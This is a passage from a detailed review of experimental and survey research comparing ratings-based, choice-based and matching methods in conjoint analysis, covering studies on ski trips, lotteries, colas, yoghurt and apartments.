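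Steady answers can also be inaccurate. Someone who offers more for three macarons than for two because three usually cost more may be reporting the market's price, and would still rather have two today. *Preference Reversals in Willingness to Pay and Choice* (O'Donnell and Evers, 2019) found that choices favoured goods people buy for pleasure, while willingness to pay favoured useful goods, which might have a similar cause.

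The set of options can also affect what people choose. In 19 studies by Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023), adding an option that was worse than both of the others led more people to choose the higher-quality one over the more affordable one. A rating of a single product doesn't depend on such a set. However, several teams have failed to replicate another proposed effect of the choice set, the attraction effect, in which an option gains share when a clearly worse version of it is added. In nine preregistered replications of earlier studies, Evangelidis also found that the option to choose nothing did not consistently take share from any particular type of alternative. This is mildly reassuring for choice-based conjoint, where "none of these" is a common answer.

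## Experiments in which the correct values are known

People favoured different engineers when choosing than when matching, so at least one of the two methods must have distorted what they valued. The experiment cannot show which, because nobody knows how much weight technical knowledge should have had.

In *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002) asked participants to act as agents for a company and told them what it valued in a ski trip. The researchers could then compare the part-worths from ratings, choices and matching with the ones participants were trying to express.

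### Buying ski trips for a company

In the first study, 80 MBA students imagined working for a firm that selects and markets ski holidays. The trips had five attributes with three levels each. In one version, price ($900, $600 or $300) carried 36% of the total weight, slope quality 28%, the chance of excellent snow 16%, travel time 11% and night life 9%. The students saw these values only as bars. The length of each bar showed the value of going from the worst level to the best. A dark part showed the step from worst to middle, and a light part showed the step from middle to best. The two parts were equally long, so going from $900 to $600 was worth as much as going from $600 to $300.

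Training consisted of seven choices and nine matching exercises. In one exercise, students named the price at which a trip with a 90% chance of good snow would be as good as a $300 trip with a 50% chance. The better snow is worth 16/36 of the $600 price range, or $267, so the answer is about $570. The computer praised answers within 10% of the correct one and told students when they were off by more than 20%. The bars had no numbers and the students had no ruler, so they judged the lengths by eye. They did not practice rating, but the computer showed them the best possible trip as a 9 and the worst as a 1.

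Each student then rated 18 trips, made 18 choices among three trips and completed 18 matching tasks, with the bars always in view. In each matching task, they first picked the better of two trips without seeing the prices. The computer then showed the price of the other trip, and they stated the price for their preferred trip that would make the two equally good. They earned $10 for taking part and around $5 more depending on how closely they followed the company's values.

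Huber and colleagues pooled the answers and estimated part-worths from each task, using regression for the ratings and the matching prices, and a logit model for the choices. They set the worst level of every attribute to zero and multiplied each set of part-worths by the single number that brought it closest to the targets. This removes differences in scale but does not affect attribute importances or low-end weights (the share of an attribute's value range that lies between its worst and middle levels).

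Other versions of the study put slope quality first and price second, or replaced price with waiting time at the lift. The results barely changed, so the students do not seem to have been reporting their own feelings about money.

A second study assigned nonlinear values to 60 MBA students and gave them somewhat more training. For some attributes, most of the value came from avoiding the worst level, and for others it came from reaching the best. A second group had these patterns reversed, so the average over both groups matched the linear values of the first study. Price, the most important attribute, was linear for both groups.

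| | Choice | Ratings | Matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error in low-end weight, straight values | +39% | +18% | +6% |
| Error in low-end weight, curved values | +30% | +21% | −5% |
| Error in weight of top attribute, straight values | −7% | −9% | +46% |
| Error in weight of top attribute, curved values | −9% | −21% | +23% |
| Seconds per answer, straight values | 19 | 11 | 26 |
| Seconds per answer, curved values | 48 | 20 | 53 |
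| Confidence (0–100), straight values | 63 | 57 | 43 |
| Confidence (0–100), curved values | 59 | 51 | 51 |

### Bad levels weighed too much

The errors in the table are percentages of the correct figure. In the first study, the correct low-end weight was 50% for every attribute. The choices implied an average of about 70%, the ratings 59% and the matching answers 53%. When making choices, people therefore treated the step from worst to middle as worth more than twice the step from middle to best, although the bar showed the two steps as equal in length.

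An error of this size can change which trip scores higher. Suppose two attributes matter equally, each with a range of 1, and one trip is middling on both while another is best on one and worst on the other. With a low-end weight of 50%, both trips score 1.0. With 70%, the middling trip scores 1.4 and the uneven one still scores 1.0. The company would end up with too many middling trips.

Huber and colleagues offer two explanations, which may both be right. People may take the middle level as a reference point and react more strongly to falling below it than to rising above it, as they do with losses and gains of money. This could affect both choices and ratings. People who choose may also begin by rejecting any trip with a very bad feature, however good its other features are. Matching gives people a second trip to use as a reference and directs their attention to differences between the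 trips.

Matching also followed the curved values quite accurately. This suggests that it did well in the first study not only because people who match tend to treat all steps as equal, which happened to be correct there. Choices and ratings inflated the low end most when its correct weight was small (29%), and the error shrank or reversed when the correct weight was 72%. This contradicts Klein and Bither's older idea that people save effort by ignoring small differences in value, which would lead them to exaggerate whichever step is larger.

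Part of that pattern could be blurring, since people who cannot reproduce a curve tend to flatten it. The ratings showed nearly the same curvature whichever way the company's values bent. But blurring alone would raise the low weights and lower the high ones, leaving the average near 50%. The averages were about 65% for choices and 60% for ratings, so there was also a real shift towards the bad levels.

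The evidence that choice is more biased than rating in this respect is weaker than the evidence that both are biased, because the difference between them was significant in the first study but not in the second. In both studies, people were most confident in their choices and found choosing the most realistic task, so confidence is a poor guide to which answers are free of this error.

### The top attribute

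Matching overstated the importance of the attribute that people adjusted. In the first study, it put that importance at about 53% instead of the correct 36%, which left 47% for the other four attributes instead of 64%. If those four keep the same importance relative to one another, each is worth about half as much as it should be in units of the adjusted attribute, and the $267 improvement in snow would come out at roughly $135. With the second study's smaller error, it would come out at about $190.

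This is the compatibility effect again. It probably arises because people start from the price of the other trip and do not adjust far enough from it. The attribute they adjusted was always the most important one, which might have contributed, but importance alone cannot be the reason because choices and ratings gave the same attribute slightly too little weight. Matching still reproduced the relative weights of the other attributes very well. Huber and colleagues conclude that asking employees to put a dollar value on two health benefits should show fairly accurately how the benefits compare, but undervalue both.

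In both choices and ratings, people made a different mistake, weighting the three most important attributes too equally. When the company's weights for two of these attributes differed by 10 percentage points, the weights people expressed differed by only about 7 points in the first study and 6 in the second. Someone comparing the two methods in an ordinary survey would see similar weights and might mistake the agreement for accuracy.

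The researchers expected people to overweight the most important attribute when choosing, as the prominence effect implies, but found no sign of this. They point out that earlier experiments mostly used two attributes and asked people for their own preferences. With five bars on the screen, people may have thought it unreasonable to concentrate on one attribute and found it easier to save effort by treating the main ones as about equal.

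### Could noise have produced these errors?

In the simplest case, careless answers could not have produced the same results, because extra noise changes only the scale of the part-worths and leaves the low-end weight at 50%. This matters because Hensher and colleagues attribute most differences between methods to noise.

Huber and colleagues simulated responses with varying amounts of noise, both within and between people, because pooling answers from people who differ in how erratic they are could affect the results. The noise shrank the differences between part-worths and made them less consistent, but it did not produce the extra weight on bad levels or the observed pattern of attribute weights. They also considered whether students had remembered only the order of the bars by length. If so, the mistakes in the order of the part-worths should have gone in all directions, but more than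 80% of them favoured the low end.

Noise could make the bad levels of an attribute influence people's answers more than the good ones, if people judge the bad levels more precisely. The researchers simulated the effect this way but saw little point in separating it from extra weight on the bad levels. The result is the same for a company that wants its values applied correctly.

Later work makes uneven noise more plausible. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, argue that a comparison is hard when each option has large advantages over the other. A phone plan at $11 a month and $3.45 per gigabyte is easy to compare with one at $10.95 and $4.45, because the monthly fees are almost the same. If the first plan instead costs $32 a month and $1.60 per gigabyte, the buyer has to weigh a much higher fee against much cheaper data. In their model, the precision of a comparison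 depends on the difference in value divided by the distance between the options. Their experiments covered goods with assigned values, lotteries and delayed payments. In all three, people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on a repeated question with the hardest trade-offs than with the easiest.

According to the model, difficulty makes choices between two options noisy but not biased, and it pulls prices towards the middle of the available range. Shubatt and Yang tested the second prediction with lotteries and delayed payments. A similar pull could have contributed to the matching error in the ski-trip studies, because prices that stay too close together make everything except price look less valuable. It does not obviously explain why bad levels got too much weight in choices. However, those choices were among three trips, where the model does allow distortions,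 so a new simulation with this kind of noise would be worth running.

### What displayed values leave out

To make a judgment, people have to understand the options, work out how much each attribute matters, and express the result as a rating, choice or match. The ski-trip studies isolate the last stage, because the company had already decided what mattered and the bars were always in view. Someone choosing their own holiday may not know how much they care about night life, and may give a different answer depending on how a researcher asks. Huber and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on how well people can express values through each task.

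The set-up resembles some real work, such as that of a purchasing manager, or of annotators who apply a developer's guidelines to AI outputs. The results are harder to use for correcting answers in an ordinary conjoint survey. If choices imply a low-end weight of 70%, respondents may have exaggerated a true weight of 50%, or they may really care that much about avoiding the worst level. Dividing by 1.39 would be wrong in the second case, and the curved values suggest that the error depends on the true weight anyway.

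The comparison may also be slightly unfair to ratings, because rating was the only task without practice exercises. Huber and colleagues accept that this could partly explain the muted curves, but they think the difficulty of turning values into numbers on an arbitrary scale matters more. When the values became curved, people spent 29 more seconds on each choice but only nine more on each rating, perhaps because they could not see how extra effort would make a rating more correct.

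### Choices with a right answer in money

Economists use a similar technique, called induced values, in which the researcher assigns a cash value to an otherwise worthless object. These experiments usually count mistakes and do not estimate attribute weights, so they show more about how reliable answers are than about how they are biased.

*Discrete Choice under Oaths* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which students chose between two coloured tokens or bought neither. A small yellow square was worth £8, made up of £0.50 for its size, £1.50 for its colour and £6 for its shape. At a cost of £3 it yielded a profit of £5, which made it a better choice than a large red circle that was worth £6.50 and cost £2, for a profit of £4.50. Choosing at random would give the right answer a third of the time. When the choices were hypothetical, students got 56% right. Paying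 them by results raised this to 60%, providing a calculator raised it to 62%, and doing both raised it to 65%. Only the 65% differed significantly from the original 56%. Luchini and Watson (2014) had already concluded from such experiments, in *Are choice experiments reliable?*, that choices fail to reveal people's values.

The mistakes seem partly systematic, probably because certain pairs of tokens misled many students in the same way. In the hypothetical group, 45% of students got exactly six of the nine choices right. If each choice had independently had a 56% chance of being right, only about 22% would have done so.

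Signing an oath to tell the truth raised the share of correct choices to 78%, more than money or a calculator had. Oaths to do the task or one's duty conscientiously made people take longer to choose but left the share at 64% and 62% respectively. Jacquemet and colleagues infer that people who haven't sworn to tell the truth sometimes pick the wrong token deliberately. This is hard to reconcile with the wrong choices in the paid groups, where people lost money by choosing wrongly.

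Choices may still be more accurate than stated prices. In *Comparing experimental auctions and real choice experiments in food choice*, Caputo, Lagoudakis and colleagues (2023) gave 264 consumers simpler tokens with two attributes and a price. One group made choices, and the other three bid in different kinds of auction in which the best strategy is to bid exactly what the token is worth. People chose the most profitable option 81% of the time. Few bids matched the value exactly, but this comparison favors choice, because a random choice is right a third of the time and a random bid almost never is. The researchers therefore also counted any bid within $1 of the value as correct, which gives a random bid about the same chance of being right as a random choice. Even the best auction did worse than choice by this measure. *Induced-Value Tests of Contingent Valuation Elicitation Mechanisms*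 likewise found that yes-or-no answers departed from the assigned values less often than answers in several more detailed formats.

### Ratings and choices among ranked lotteries

*Optimizing Choice Architectures* (Schneider, Deck and colleagues, 2018) is a closer test of ratings against choices. The study's 120 undergraduates evaluated sets of 16 lotteries that each paid either $20 or nothing. The chance of winning ranged from 35% to 80%, but students had to work it out by adding up the odds of several kinds of card. Anyone who prefers more money to less should pick the lottery with the highest chance of winning, whatever they think about risk. Each student chose a lottery, rated the lotteries on a seven-point scale of happy faces, and stated what they would pay for each. The rating and pricing tasks came in two forms, showing all 16 lotteries together or one at a time.

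| How people answered | All 16 together | One at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing one | 74% | – |
| Rating | 72% | 59% |
| Naming prices | 68% | 52% |

The table shows how often the best lottery was put first, with ties broken at random. The ordinary comparison, between choice and single ratings, is 74% against 59%, an advantage for choice of almost 16 points before rounding. About 13 of those points come from seeing all the lotteries together and only two from choosing. Seeing the lotteries together had a significant effect on both ratings and prices, but none of the differences between choosing, rating and pricing were significant by this measure. Schneider and colleagues stress that the order was always choice, then ratings, then prices, including in a follow-up study with 60 new students. Measured by the average rank of the selected lottery, choice did significantly better than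 pricing, but not significantly better than rating.

Choosing was also quicker, with a median of 79 seconds against 150 for rating the same 16 lotteries together. Unusually, however, only the top-rated lottery counted for payment in the rating task. Seven students gave one lottery a high rating and all the others the same lower one. That is a sensible way to get the best lottery, but it turns the ratings into a choice and doesn't show what the students thought of the other 15.

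### Scoring or comparing facts

Researchers have also compared scores with pairwise choices on questions of fact. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), online workers either estimated a quantity for each item or said which of two items had more of it. The researchers converted the estimates into comparisons, counting ties as half an error.

| Quantity judged | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time for the task, comparing / scoring |
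| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s / 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s / 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s / 134 s |

Direct comparisons were more accurate than comparisons calculated from scores in all five tasks, though only slightly in some. People therefore probably don't compare two items by scoring each in their heads and subtracting, because direct comparisons should then be no more accurate than calculated ones.

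A single score still carries more information than a single comparison. In the paper's statistical model, the estimates' error falls at the same rate under both methods as answers accumulate. The better method therefore depends on how noisy each kind of answer is and how widely the items differ, not on how many answers are collected. The researchers checked this by combining the answers of groups of five workers. Comparisons gave a smaller squared error than scores for distances (0.17 against 0.33) and for pitch (0.44 against 0.51). For spelling mistakes, where comparing had reduced the errors least, the two methods were about equal (0.36 against 0.35).

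These tasks have only one attribute, so they cannot show whether scoring changes the weights people give to several attributes. Results may also differ for matters of taste. Workers judging advertising taglines, which have no right answer, disagreed with one another slightly more when comparing (44%) than when scoring (42%). *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalysed data of this kind and found stronger evidence of a difference between direct comparisons and converted scores in the more subjective tasks, such as judging taglines and search results. That evidence consists of p-values, which depend on the number of answers as well as the size of the difference, and some experiments had more than twice as many answers as others.

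## Surveys that compare ratings-based and choice-based conjoint directly

In an ordinary conjoint survey, nobody knows the correct weights, but researchers can check whether ratings and choices give the same part-worths and which set better predicts people's answers to holdout tasks. Results since the early 1990s have varied, partly because methods of estimating part-worths from choices improved a great deal over that period.

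### Student apartments

Elrod, Louviere and Davey (1992), in *An Empirical Comparison of Ratings-Based and Choice-Based Conjoint Models*, asked students to judge rental apartments. Each apartment had one or two bedrooms, was "very safe" or "fairly safe", and was about 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 miles from the university. Its rent was close to one of three levels taken from the university's listings of off-campus housing. They randomly moved some rents up or down by $20 and some distances by 0.2 miles, so that students would not keep seeing the same few numbers.

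The students rated apartments, chose among apartments, and made further choices that the researchers held out to test their models. The researchers fitted three models to each student's ratings separately and four logit models to all the students' other choices pooled together. Both kinds of model predicted well what share of the held-out choices each apartment received, and neither kind was consistently better.

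The ratings models allowed each student to have different tastes, but they needed a rule for turning scores into choices. The choice models predicted shares directly but assumed that all the students had the same tastes. Suppose 50 of 100 students care only about rent and take a cheap, distant apartment, while the other 50 care only about distance and take an expensive one near campus. If an identical expensive apartment becomes available next door to the first, the cheap apartment should keep its 50% share and the two expensive ones should get 25% each. A logit model fitted to all the students together would treat the three apartments as equally attractive and predict a third for each. In the logit formula, the ratio between two options' shares never depends on what else is on offer, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Elrod and colleagues relaxed this restriction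 in one of their choice models by adding terms that let an apartment's share depend on its particular competitors.

Latent-class models are a compromise between pooling everyone and treating each person separately. They represent the population as a few groups with different part-worths, and estimate the groups and part-worths together. Vriens, Oppewal and Wedel (1998), in *Ratings based versus choice-based latent class conjoint models*, compared such models for ratings and choices while controlling for the order of the two tasks. The groups' attribute importances differed substantially between ratings and choices, consistent with the prominence effect. The choice-based models predicted clearly better, both for the groups and for the whole sample.

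This comparison used latent classes for both ratings and choices, so the estimation method is less likely to explain the result. Grouping people may still have slightly disadvantaged ratings, because a ratings study usually collects enough data from each person to make individual estimates.

### Brand, price and small differences

Karniouchina, Moore and colleagues (2009) wrote *Issues in the use of ratings-based versus choice-based conjoint analysis* for operations managers, who use conjoint analysis to design products, select suppliers and plan how many customers a service can handle. These managers need to forecast demand, so the researchers reviewed earlier work and added new data to examine whether the survey format would change the forecast.

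The largest systematic difference was that brand name and similar attributes tended to matter more in ratings, and price and similar attributes more in choices, as the compatibility effect from the microwave oven experiments predicts. But the differences were fairly small. The two formats predicted choice shares about equally well, as long as the option to "keep on shopping" was left out. Their predictions also largely agreed on which product would win the largest share. Choices had slightly higher individual hit rates.

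A small difference in weights can go undetected in tests like these and still matter for some decisions. Suppose brand and price together span 4 units of value in a logit model, with brand accounting for 52.5% of that in the ratings data and price accounting for 52.5% in the choice data. If an expensive laptop from a known brand competes with a cheap one from an unknown brand, the known brand's predicted market share is 55% with the ratings weights and 45% with the choice weights. If one laptop has both the better brand and the lower price, its predicted share is 98% with either set of weights. Most pairs of products also differ in other ways, which further reduces the disagreement. A manager deciding between paying for a famous brand and cutting the price is in the first situation, and could reach opposite decisions depending on which survey they used.

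Karniouchina and colleagues recommend choice-based conjoint with hierarchical Bayes estimation for two reasons. Its slightly higher hit rates help firms that want to target individual customers. Choice models also make it easier to work out how competitors' reactions affect demand and how the total market grows or shrinks, which would be useful even if the two formats were equally accurate.

### The option of buying nothing

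To predict the size of a market, a model has to predict how many people will buy nothing. Many choice surveys therefore include an option such as "none of these". Suppose 1,000 people visit a shop that sells laptops A and B, and that A, B and buying nothing all have a value of 1. The logit formula predicts that a third of the visitors will choose each option, so the shop sells 667 laptops. If A's value rises to 2, its share rises to 58%, and the shares for B and buying nothing each fall to 21%. The shop now sells 788 laptops, 576 of them A.

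A model without the "none" option can only divide the existing 667 buyers between A and B. It gives A 73% of them, or 488 sales. The manufacturer would build 88 laptops too few, because the model leaves out people who would otherwise have bought nothing.

Ratings do not normally show how highly a person must rate a product before they would buy it. A laptop that scores 6 out of 10 might be good enough for one person to buy but not for another. A researcher can address this by asking how likely the person is to buy the laptop, but the answer then depends on what alternative the person imagines.

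However, someone who answers "none" when shown three laptops has not told the researcher which of them is best. The dual-response format addresses this by asking people first to pick the best option and then to say whether they would actually buy it. In *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis*, Hung, Liu and colleagues found that people took their budget into account in the second answer but not in the first, and that a model that accounts for this gives better estimates.

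Some of the extra weight that price gets in choice surveys may therefore come from the "none" option, and not from choosing as such. People would consider their budgets when they could choose "none", but not when they rated how attractive a product is. This cannot be the whole explanation, because ratings favoured the more expensive microwave oven even though people were rating how likely they were to buy it, which should have made them think of their budgets.

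### Cola in Germany and Poland

*Ratings-/rankings-based versus choice-based conjoint analysis for predicting choices* (Baier, Pelka and colleagues, 2015) studied cola preferences among 787 students from Germany and Poland. Choice-based conjoint did better overall, but results differed more between the two countries than between the methods.

The same researchers analysed the data again a year later in *TCA/HB Compared to CBC/HB for Predicting Choices Among Multi-Attributed Products* (Baier, Pełka and colleagues, 2016), which gives more detail. The colas differed in brand, flavour, calories, caffeine, price per litre and bottle size. One group of 393 students judged 25 colas. The other 394 students made 18 choices, each among four colas and a "none" option. Everyone then did the same eight holdout tasks and received a voucher for a small bottle of cola.

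The first group seems to have ranked the colas, because the paper describes careless students as those who left the colas roughly in numerical order. Ranking involves comparing products, so the study did not test scoring them one at a time.

The reanalysis used hierarchical Bayes for both groups. These are the hit rates:

| | Germany | Poland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting, leaving out "none" answers | 65% | 38% |
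| Choices, leaving out "none" answers | 73% | 32% |
| Sorting, all answers | 46% | 34% |
| Choices, all answers | 71% | 34% |

Baier and colleagues consider the first two rows the fair comparison, because a model based on sorting can never predict "none" and so gets every such answer wrong. The drop from 65% to 46% implies that about 30% of the German sorting group's holdout answers were "none", compared with about 10% in Poland. But the last two rows are the relevant ones for a firm that wants to know whether people will buy at all, and there the choice model leads by 25 points in Germany.

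In Poland, the choice model did worse than sorting when "none" answers were left out. Baier and colleagues attribute the low Polish hit rates to careless answers and still conclude that choice predicts better. But they identified only about 10% of the Polish students as obviously careless, compared with 5% of the Germans. Another five careless students in every hundred would lower a hit rate of 73% by only about four points, even if the model got all their answers wrong.

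The choice model also fitted the Polish students' 18 choices nearly as well as the German students'. On average, it gave the option a student picked a probability of about 0.60 in Poland and 0.65 in Germany, compared with 0.20 for guessing. It may have predicted the Polish holdout choices badly because it had fitted noise, or because the students answered the holdout tasks differently from the earlier ones. Until someone explains the gap between fit and prediction, the Polish data are weak evidence for either format.

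The weights support the 2015 conclusion about countries. Across the six attributes, importance differed between the methods by an average of 4.2 percentage points in Germany and 3.0 in Poland. It differed more between the countries, by an average of 5.1 points in the sorting data and 6.5 in the choice data. Calorie content, for example, had an importance of 24% in the German choice data and 11% in the Polish choice data.

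Price was more important in the choices than in the sorting data, at 10% versus 3% in Germany and 19% versus 10% in Poland. This appears to confirm the pattern that Karniouchina and colleagues found, but the researchers required the value of a cola to fall as its price rose in the sorting analysis and not in the choice analysis. Without that rule, a student whose estimated part-worths rise and fall irregularly with price still has a range between the highest and the lowest, which counts as importance.

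The average part-worths are less sensitive to this problem, since irregularities in individual students' estimates partly cancel out. In Germany, the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive cola was 0.074 in the choice data and 0.029 in the sorting data, on a scale where each student's best possible cola scores 1 and the worst 0. In Poland, the gaps were 0.086 and 0.097. So price weighed more in the German choices, but the apparent difference in Poland could come from the estimation.

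Brand was more important in the German sorting data (23%) than in the German choice data (19%), again as expected. In Poland, its importance was about 25% in both.

### The same people, rating and choosing

The cola study gave the two tasks to different students. Asking the same people to do both makes it easier to tell whether their values differ between formats, and a joint model can estimate both sets of part-worths at once. Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest (2000) did this in *Combining and Comparing Consumers' Stated Preference Ratings and Choice Responses* with 909 regular yoghurt eaters from a Dutch consumer panel.

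The participants imagined having lunch in a cafeteria and deciding whether to buy a yoghurt. They first rated eight yoghurts, giving the chance from 0 to 100 that they would buy each one if it were the only yoghurt the cafeteria had. They then made eight choices, each time picking one of two yoghurts or neither.

In the joint model, as in hierarchical Bayes, each person has their own part-worths and choices follow the logit formula. A rating depends on the value of the yoghurt minus the value of buying nothing, plus random error. The model sorts the ratings into eleven categories and estimates the boundaries between them, so it does not assume that people space their ratings evenly.

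Conlon and colleagues fitted two models, one in which ratings and choices share the same part-worths and differ only in noise, and another in which the part-worths can also differ. Twthe difference in log-likelihood was 154, well above the 5% threshold of about 25, so a difference in noise alone clearly did not explain the data. With more than 14,000 answers, though, the test could detect quite small differences. More than half of the improvement in fit came from letting tastes vary more between people in one task than in the other, before letting the average weights differ.

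The tastes behind the two tasks were also closely related across people. The researchers estimated the relationship at 0.94, where 0 means the tastes are unrelated and 1 means they move together perfectly.

The following importances come from their average part-worths:

| Attribute | Choices | Ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fat content (0.5% or 3.5%) | 27% | 21% |
| Artificial flavouring | 19% | 16% |
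| Fruit content (5% or 10%) | 15% | 14% |
| Recyclable packaging | 11% | 15% |
| Price (1.50 or 1.90 guilders) | 10% | 12% |
| Creamy taste | 10% | 11% |
| Biological cultures | 8% | 10% |

The differences change how much the yoghurt eaters seem willing to pay. The choices imply that a yoghurt without artificial flavouring is worth 0.73 guilders more than one with it, while the ratings imply a difference of 0.54 guilders.

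Price weighed slightly more in the ratings, contrary to what Karniouchina and colleagues found. Conlon and colleagues suggest that people answered strategically. Someone who wants cheaper yoghurt and more new products has a reason to exaggerate the importance of price and the appeal of novelties such as recyclable packaging, and they argue that ratings allow more of this than choices do. A simpler explanation is that people spread their attention more evenly when they rate. The three attributes that mattered most in the choices weighed less in the ratings, and the other four weighed more, even creamy taste, which is neither a price nor a novelty. This roughly matches the prominence effect, which the researchers also mention. Everybody rated before choosing, so practice or fatigue may also have contributed.

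The differences hardly affected predictions. In holdout tasks with two yoghurts, a model based only on choices missed the actual shares by an average of 9.2 percentage points. The joint model with identical part-worths missed by 7.1 points, and the version that fitted best missed by 7.7. With four or six yoghurts, the three models were within half a point of one another. The model that the statistical test rejected was therefore at least as good as the others at predicting. Conlon and colleagues point to Robyn Dawes's finding that additive models can predict choices well even when their weights are only roughly right. If so, a good score on holdout tasks says little about whether the weights are correct. (The study did not test a model based on ratings alone.)

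### Turning ratings into choices in environmental surveys

Environmental economists focus more on the weights themselves, because they use them to estimate the money value of things that people don't buy, such as forests. Boyle, Holmes and colleagues (2001), in *A Comparison of Conjoint Analysis Response Formats*, surveyed people about forests in Maine. Separate groups rated the options, ranked them or chose one. The researchers then converted ratings into rankings and choices, and rankings into choices, and checked whether the results matched those from the groups that had ranked or chosen directly.

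In the Maine survey, this kind of conversion, which Hensher and colleagues recommend, did not show that the formats agree. One difficulty was that people often gave several options the same rating. Letting people reject all the options also affected some estimates.

The review by Conlon and colleagues describes a 1999 study in which Cameron and colleagues gave seven separate samples one task each: one real choice, three kinds of hypothetical choice, one rating task and two questions about willingness to pay. After allowing for different amounts of noise, Cameron and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the same values lay behind the ratings and the choices, but the answers about willingness to pay differed from the rest. A comparison between separate samples is less sensitive than one that follows the same people through both tasks, which may be why the yoghurt study found a difference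 between ratings and choices and this one did not.

### The format or the estimation method?

Between 1992 and 2009, analysts went from fitting one model to everybody's choices to estimating part-worths for each person. Choice could have improved relative to ratings for that reason alone. The table lists the studies that tested predictions, along with how each dealt with differences between people:

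| Study | Differences between people | Weights | Holdout tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elrod and colleagues (apartments) | Individual models for ratings, pooled models for choices | – | Neither format better |
| Vriens and colleagues | Latent classes in both formats | Substantially different | Choices clearly better |
| Conlon and colleagues (yoghurt) | Individual tastes in both formats | More even in ratings | Adding ratings to choices made little difference |
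| Karniouchina and colleagues | Individual predictions in both formats | Brand slightly heavier in ratings, price in choices | Similar shares, slightly higher hit rates for choices |
| Baier and colleagues (cola, Germany) | Hierarchical Bayes in both formats | Price heavier in choices | Choices better |
| Baier and colleagues (cola, Poland) | Hierarchical Bayes in both formats | Brand equal, price unclear | Sorting better |

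Baier and colleagues cite seven comparisons, including most of these and one by William Moore from 2004, as showing that choice-based conjoint does better in many cases, especially with hierarchical Bayes. That somewhat overstates the results, which include a draw and a narrow win.

The German cola data can roughly separate the two influences. The 2015 analysis used the sorting data to estimate part-worths for each student separately, and its hit rate was 62.6%. Hierarchical Bayes raised the hit rate to 64.8%, but the choice model reached 72.6%. So the better estimation method accounts for about two points of the ten-point gap. The remaining eight come from the difference between sorting and choosing and from anything else that differed between the groups, including the choice task's close resemblance to the holdout tasks.

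Those eight points may not apply to other studies. The cola model has 14 part-worths and a constant, and each student judged 25 colas, enough to estimate all 15 numbers without using other people's answers. Hierarchical Bayes helps more when the questionnaire is short. Lenk, DeSarbo and colleagues (1996), in *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis*, developed it for evaluations of profiles to recover differences between people from fewer questions. It could have helped more in the typical commercial study of the 1980s, with its 16 ratings and 17 unknowns.

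Another possible cause is the common assumption that equal steps on a rating scale stand for equal steps in value. Harrison, Gillespie and Fields, in *Analysis of Cardinal and Ordinal Assumptions in Conjoint Analysis*, counted 23 conjoint studies in agricultural economics from 1990 to 2001, 17 of which used such scales. Their tests rejected the assumption, but in their data the estimates of value did not differ between a model that relies on it and one that uses only the order of the ratings.

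### Do ratings lack a theory of choice?

Some critics think these comparisons don't settle which method is better. Louviere, Flynn and Carson (2010) argue in *Discrete Choice Experiments Are Not Conjoint Analysis* that ratings-based conjoint has no theory of how people choose. It grew out of conjoint measurement, which in their view describes the behaviour of sets of numbers rather than people, and people's rankings generally violate its axioms. Almost none of the later practical improvements, such as ratings and regression, came from a theory of behaviour either. Choice experiments, by contrast, start from random-utility theory.

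They conclude from this that a forecaster who applies results from a low-noise survey to a noisy market has to rescale the part-worths, and that regression on ratings provides no theory for doing so. They also argue that ratings have no natural baseline, such as buying nothing. People could rank a Ferrari, a Hummer and a Rolls-Royce even if they could afford none of them, so their rankings would not show what they would buy.

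Louviere and colleagues do not accept holdout tasks as a test either. They argue that predicting more answers from the same survey shows that people are consistent, not that the model describes their behaviour in a market. They call hit-rate tests "even worse" because the measure has no known statistical properties. By that standard, neither the German cola data, where choice-based conjoint predicted better, nor the apartment study, where the two methods tied, shows which method better describes market behaviour.

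Ratings did not do badly when converted into shares in the comparisons by Elrod and colleagues or Karniouchina and colleagues, which suggests that the missing theory is not a serious practical handicap. These were fairly easy tests, however, because the holdout tasks came from the same kind of survey as the ratings. People were probably about as attentive in both, and rescaling was hardly a problem.

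The yoghurt study answers the criticism more directly. Conlon and colleagues derived the ratings from the same random-utility model as the choices, with "buying nothing" as the reference point and an explicit error term. The usual regression lacks a theory, but a researcher can ask for ratings without using it. Louviere and colleagues nearly concede this when they note that analysts can keep only the order of the ratings and treat it as a series of implied choices.

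The criticism is strongest for the option of buying nothing. The German sorting data could not predict "none" at all, so their hit rate was only 46%, against 71% for choices. This is the widest gap in any of these studies. But a differently worded question, like the one about the chance of buying a yoghurt, would have closed at least part of the gap.

Like Hensher and colleagues, Louviere and colleagues point out that part-worths from different tasks are often close to proportional. Cameron and colleagues found that part-worths from ratings and choices were proportional, but in the yoghurt study they were not. The yoghurt result is a problem for anyone who uses ratings to predict choices, and equally for the idea that people have the same values in every task and only the noise changes.

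## How the warm-up, the mix of questions and the test change the winner

In the cola study, the holdout tasks looked much like the choice questions, which may have helped the choice model win. A method's score can also depend on what people did earlier in the survey.

### Ratings improve with practice

*The Effectiveness of Alternative Preference Elicitation Procedures in Predicting Choice* surveyed a large national sample about refrigerators. People completed an ACA interview and rated full profiles, and the researchers tested how well each method predicted holdout choices. ACA predicted them better than ratings people gave without a warm-up. But the ratings were significantly more accurate when they came after other tasks than when they came first.

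If the order has little effect on ACA's score, ACA will compare better with the ratings when the survey starts with the ratings than when it ends with them.

ACA introduces people to the product, so by the time they rate whole refrigerators, they know the range of prices and have thought about which features they care about. People who start with the ratings have to work this out on the first few profiles, and their early scores count as much in the regression as the later ones. We would expect this from Hsee's experiments, since an attribute has little influence on people who don't know what its levels mean.

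Alternatively, someone who has just told a computer that price matters most may stick to that answer for the rest of the survey, in both the ratings and the holdout choices. The ratings would then predict better because the interview had taught people a rule, which they might forget in a shop. Researchers cannot distinguish this from real learning by looking at holdout choices from the same survey.

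### Brand loses weight as people keep choosing

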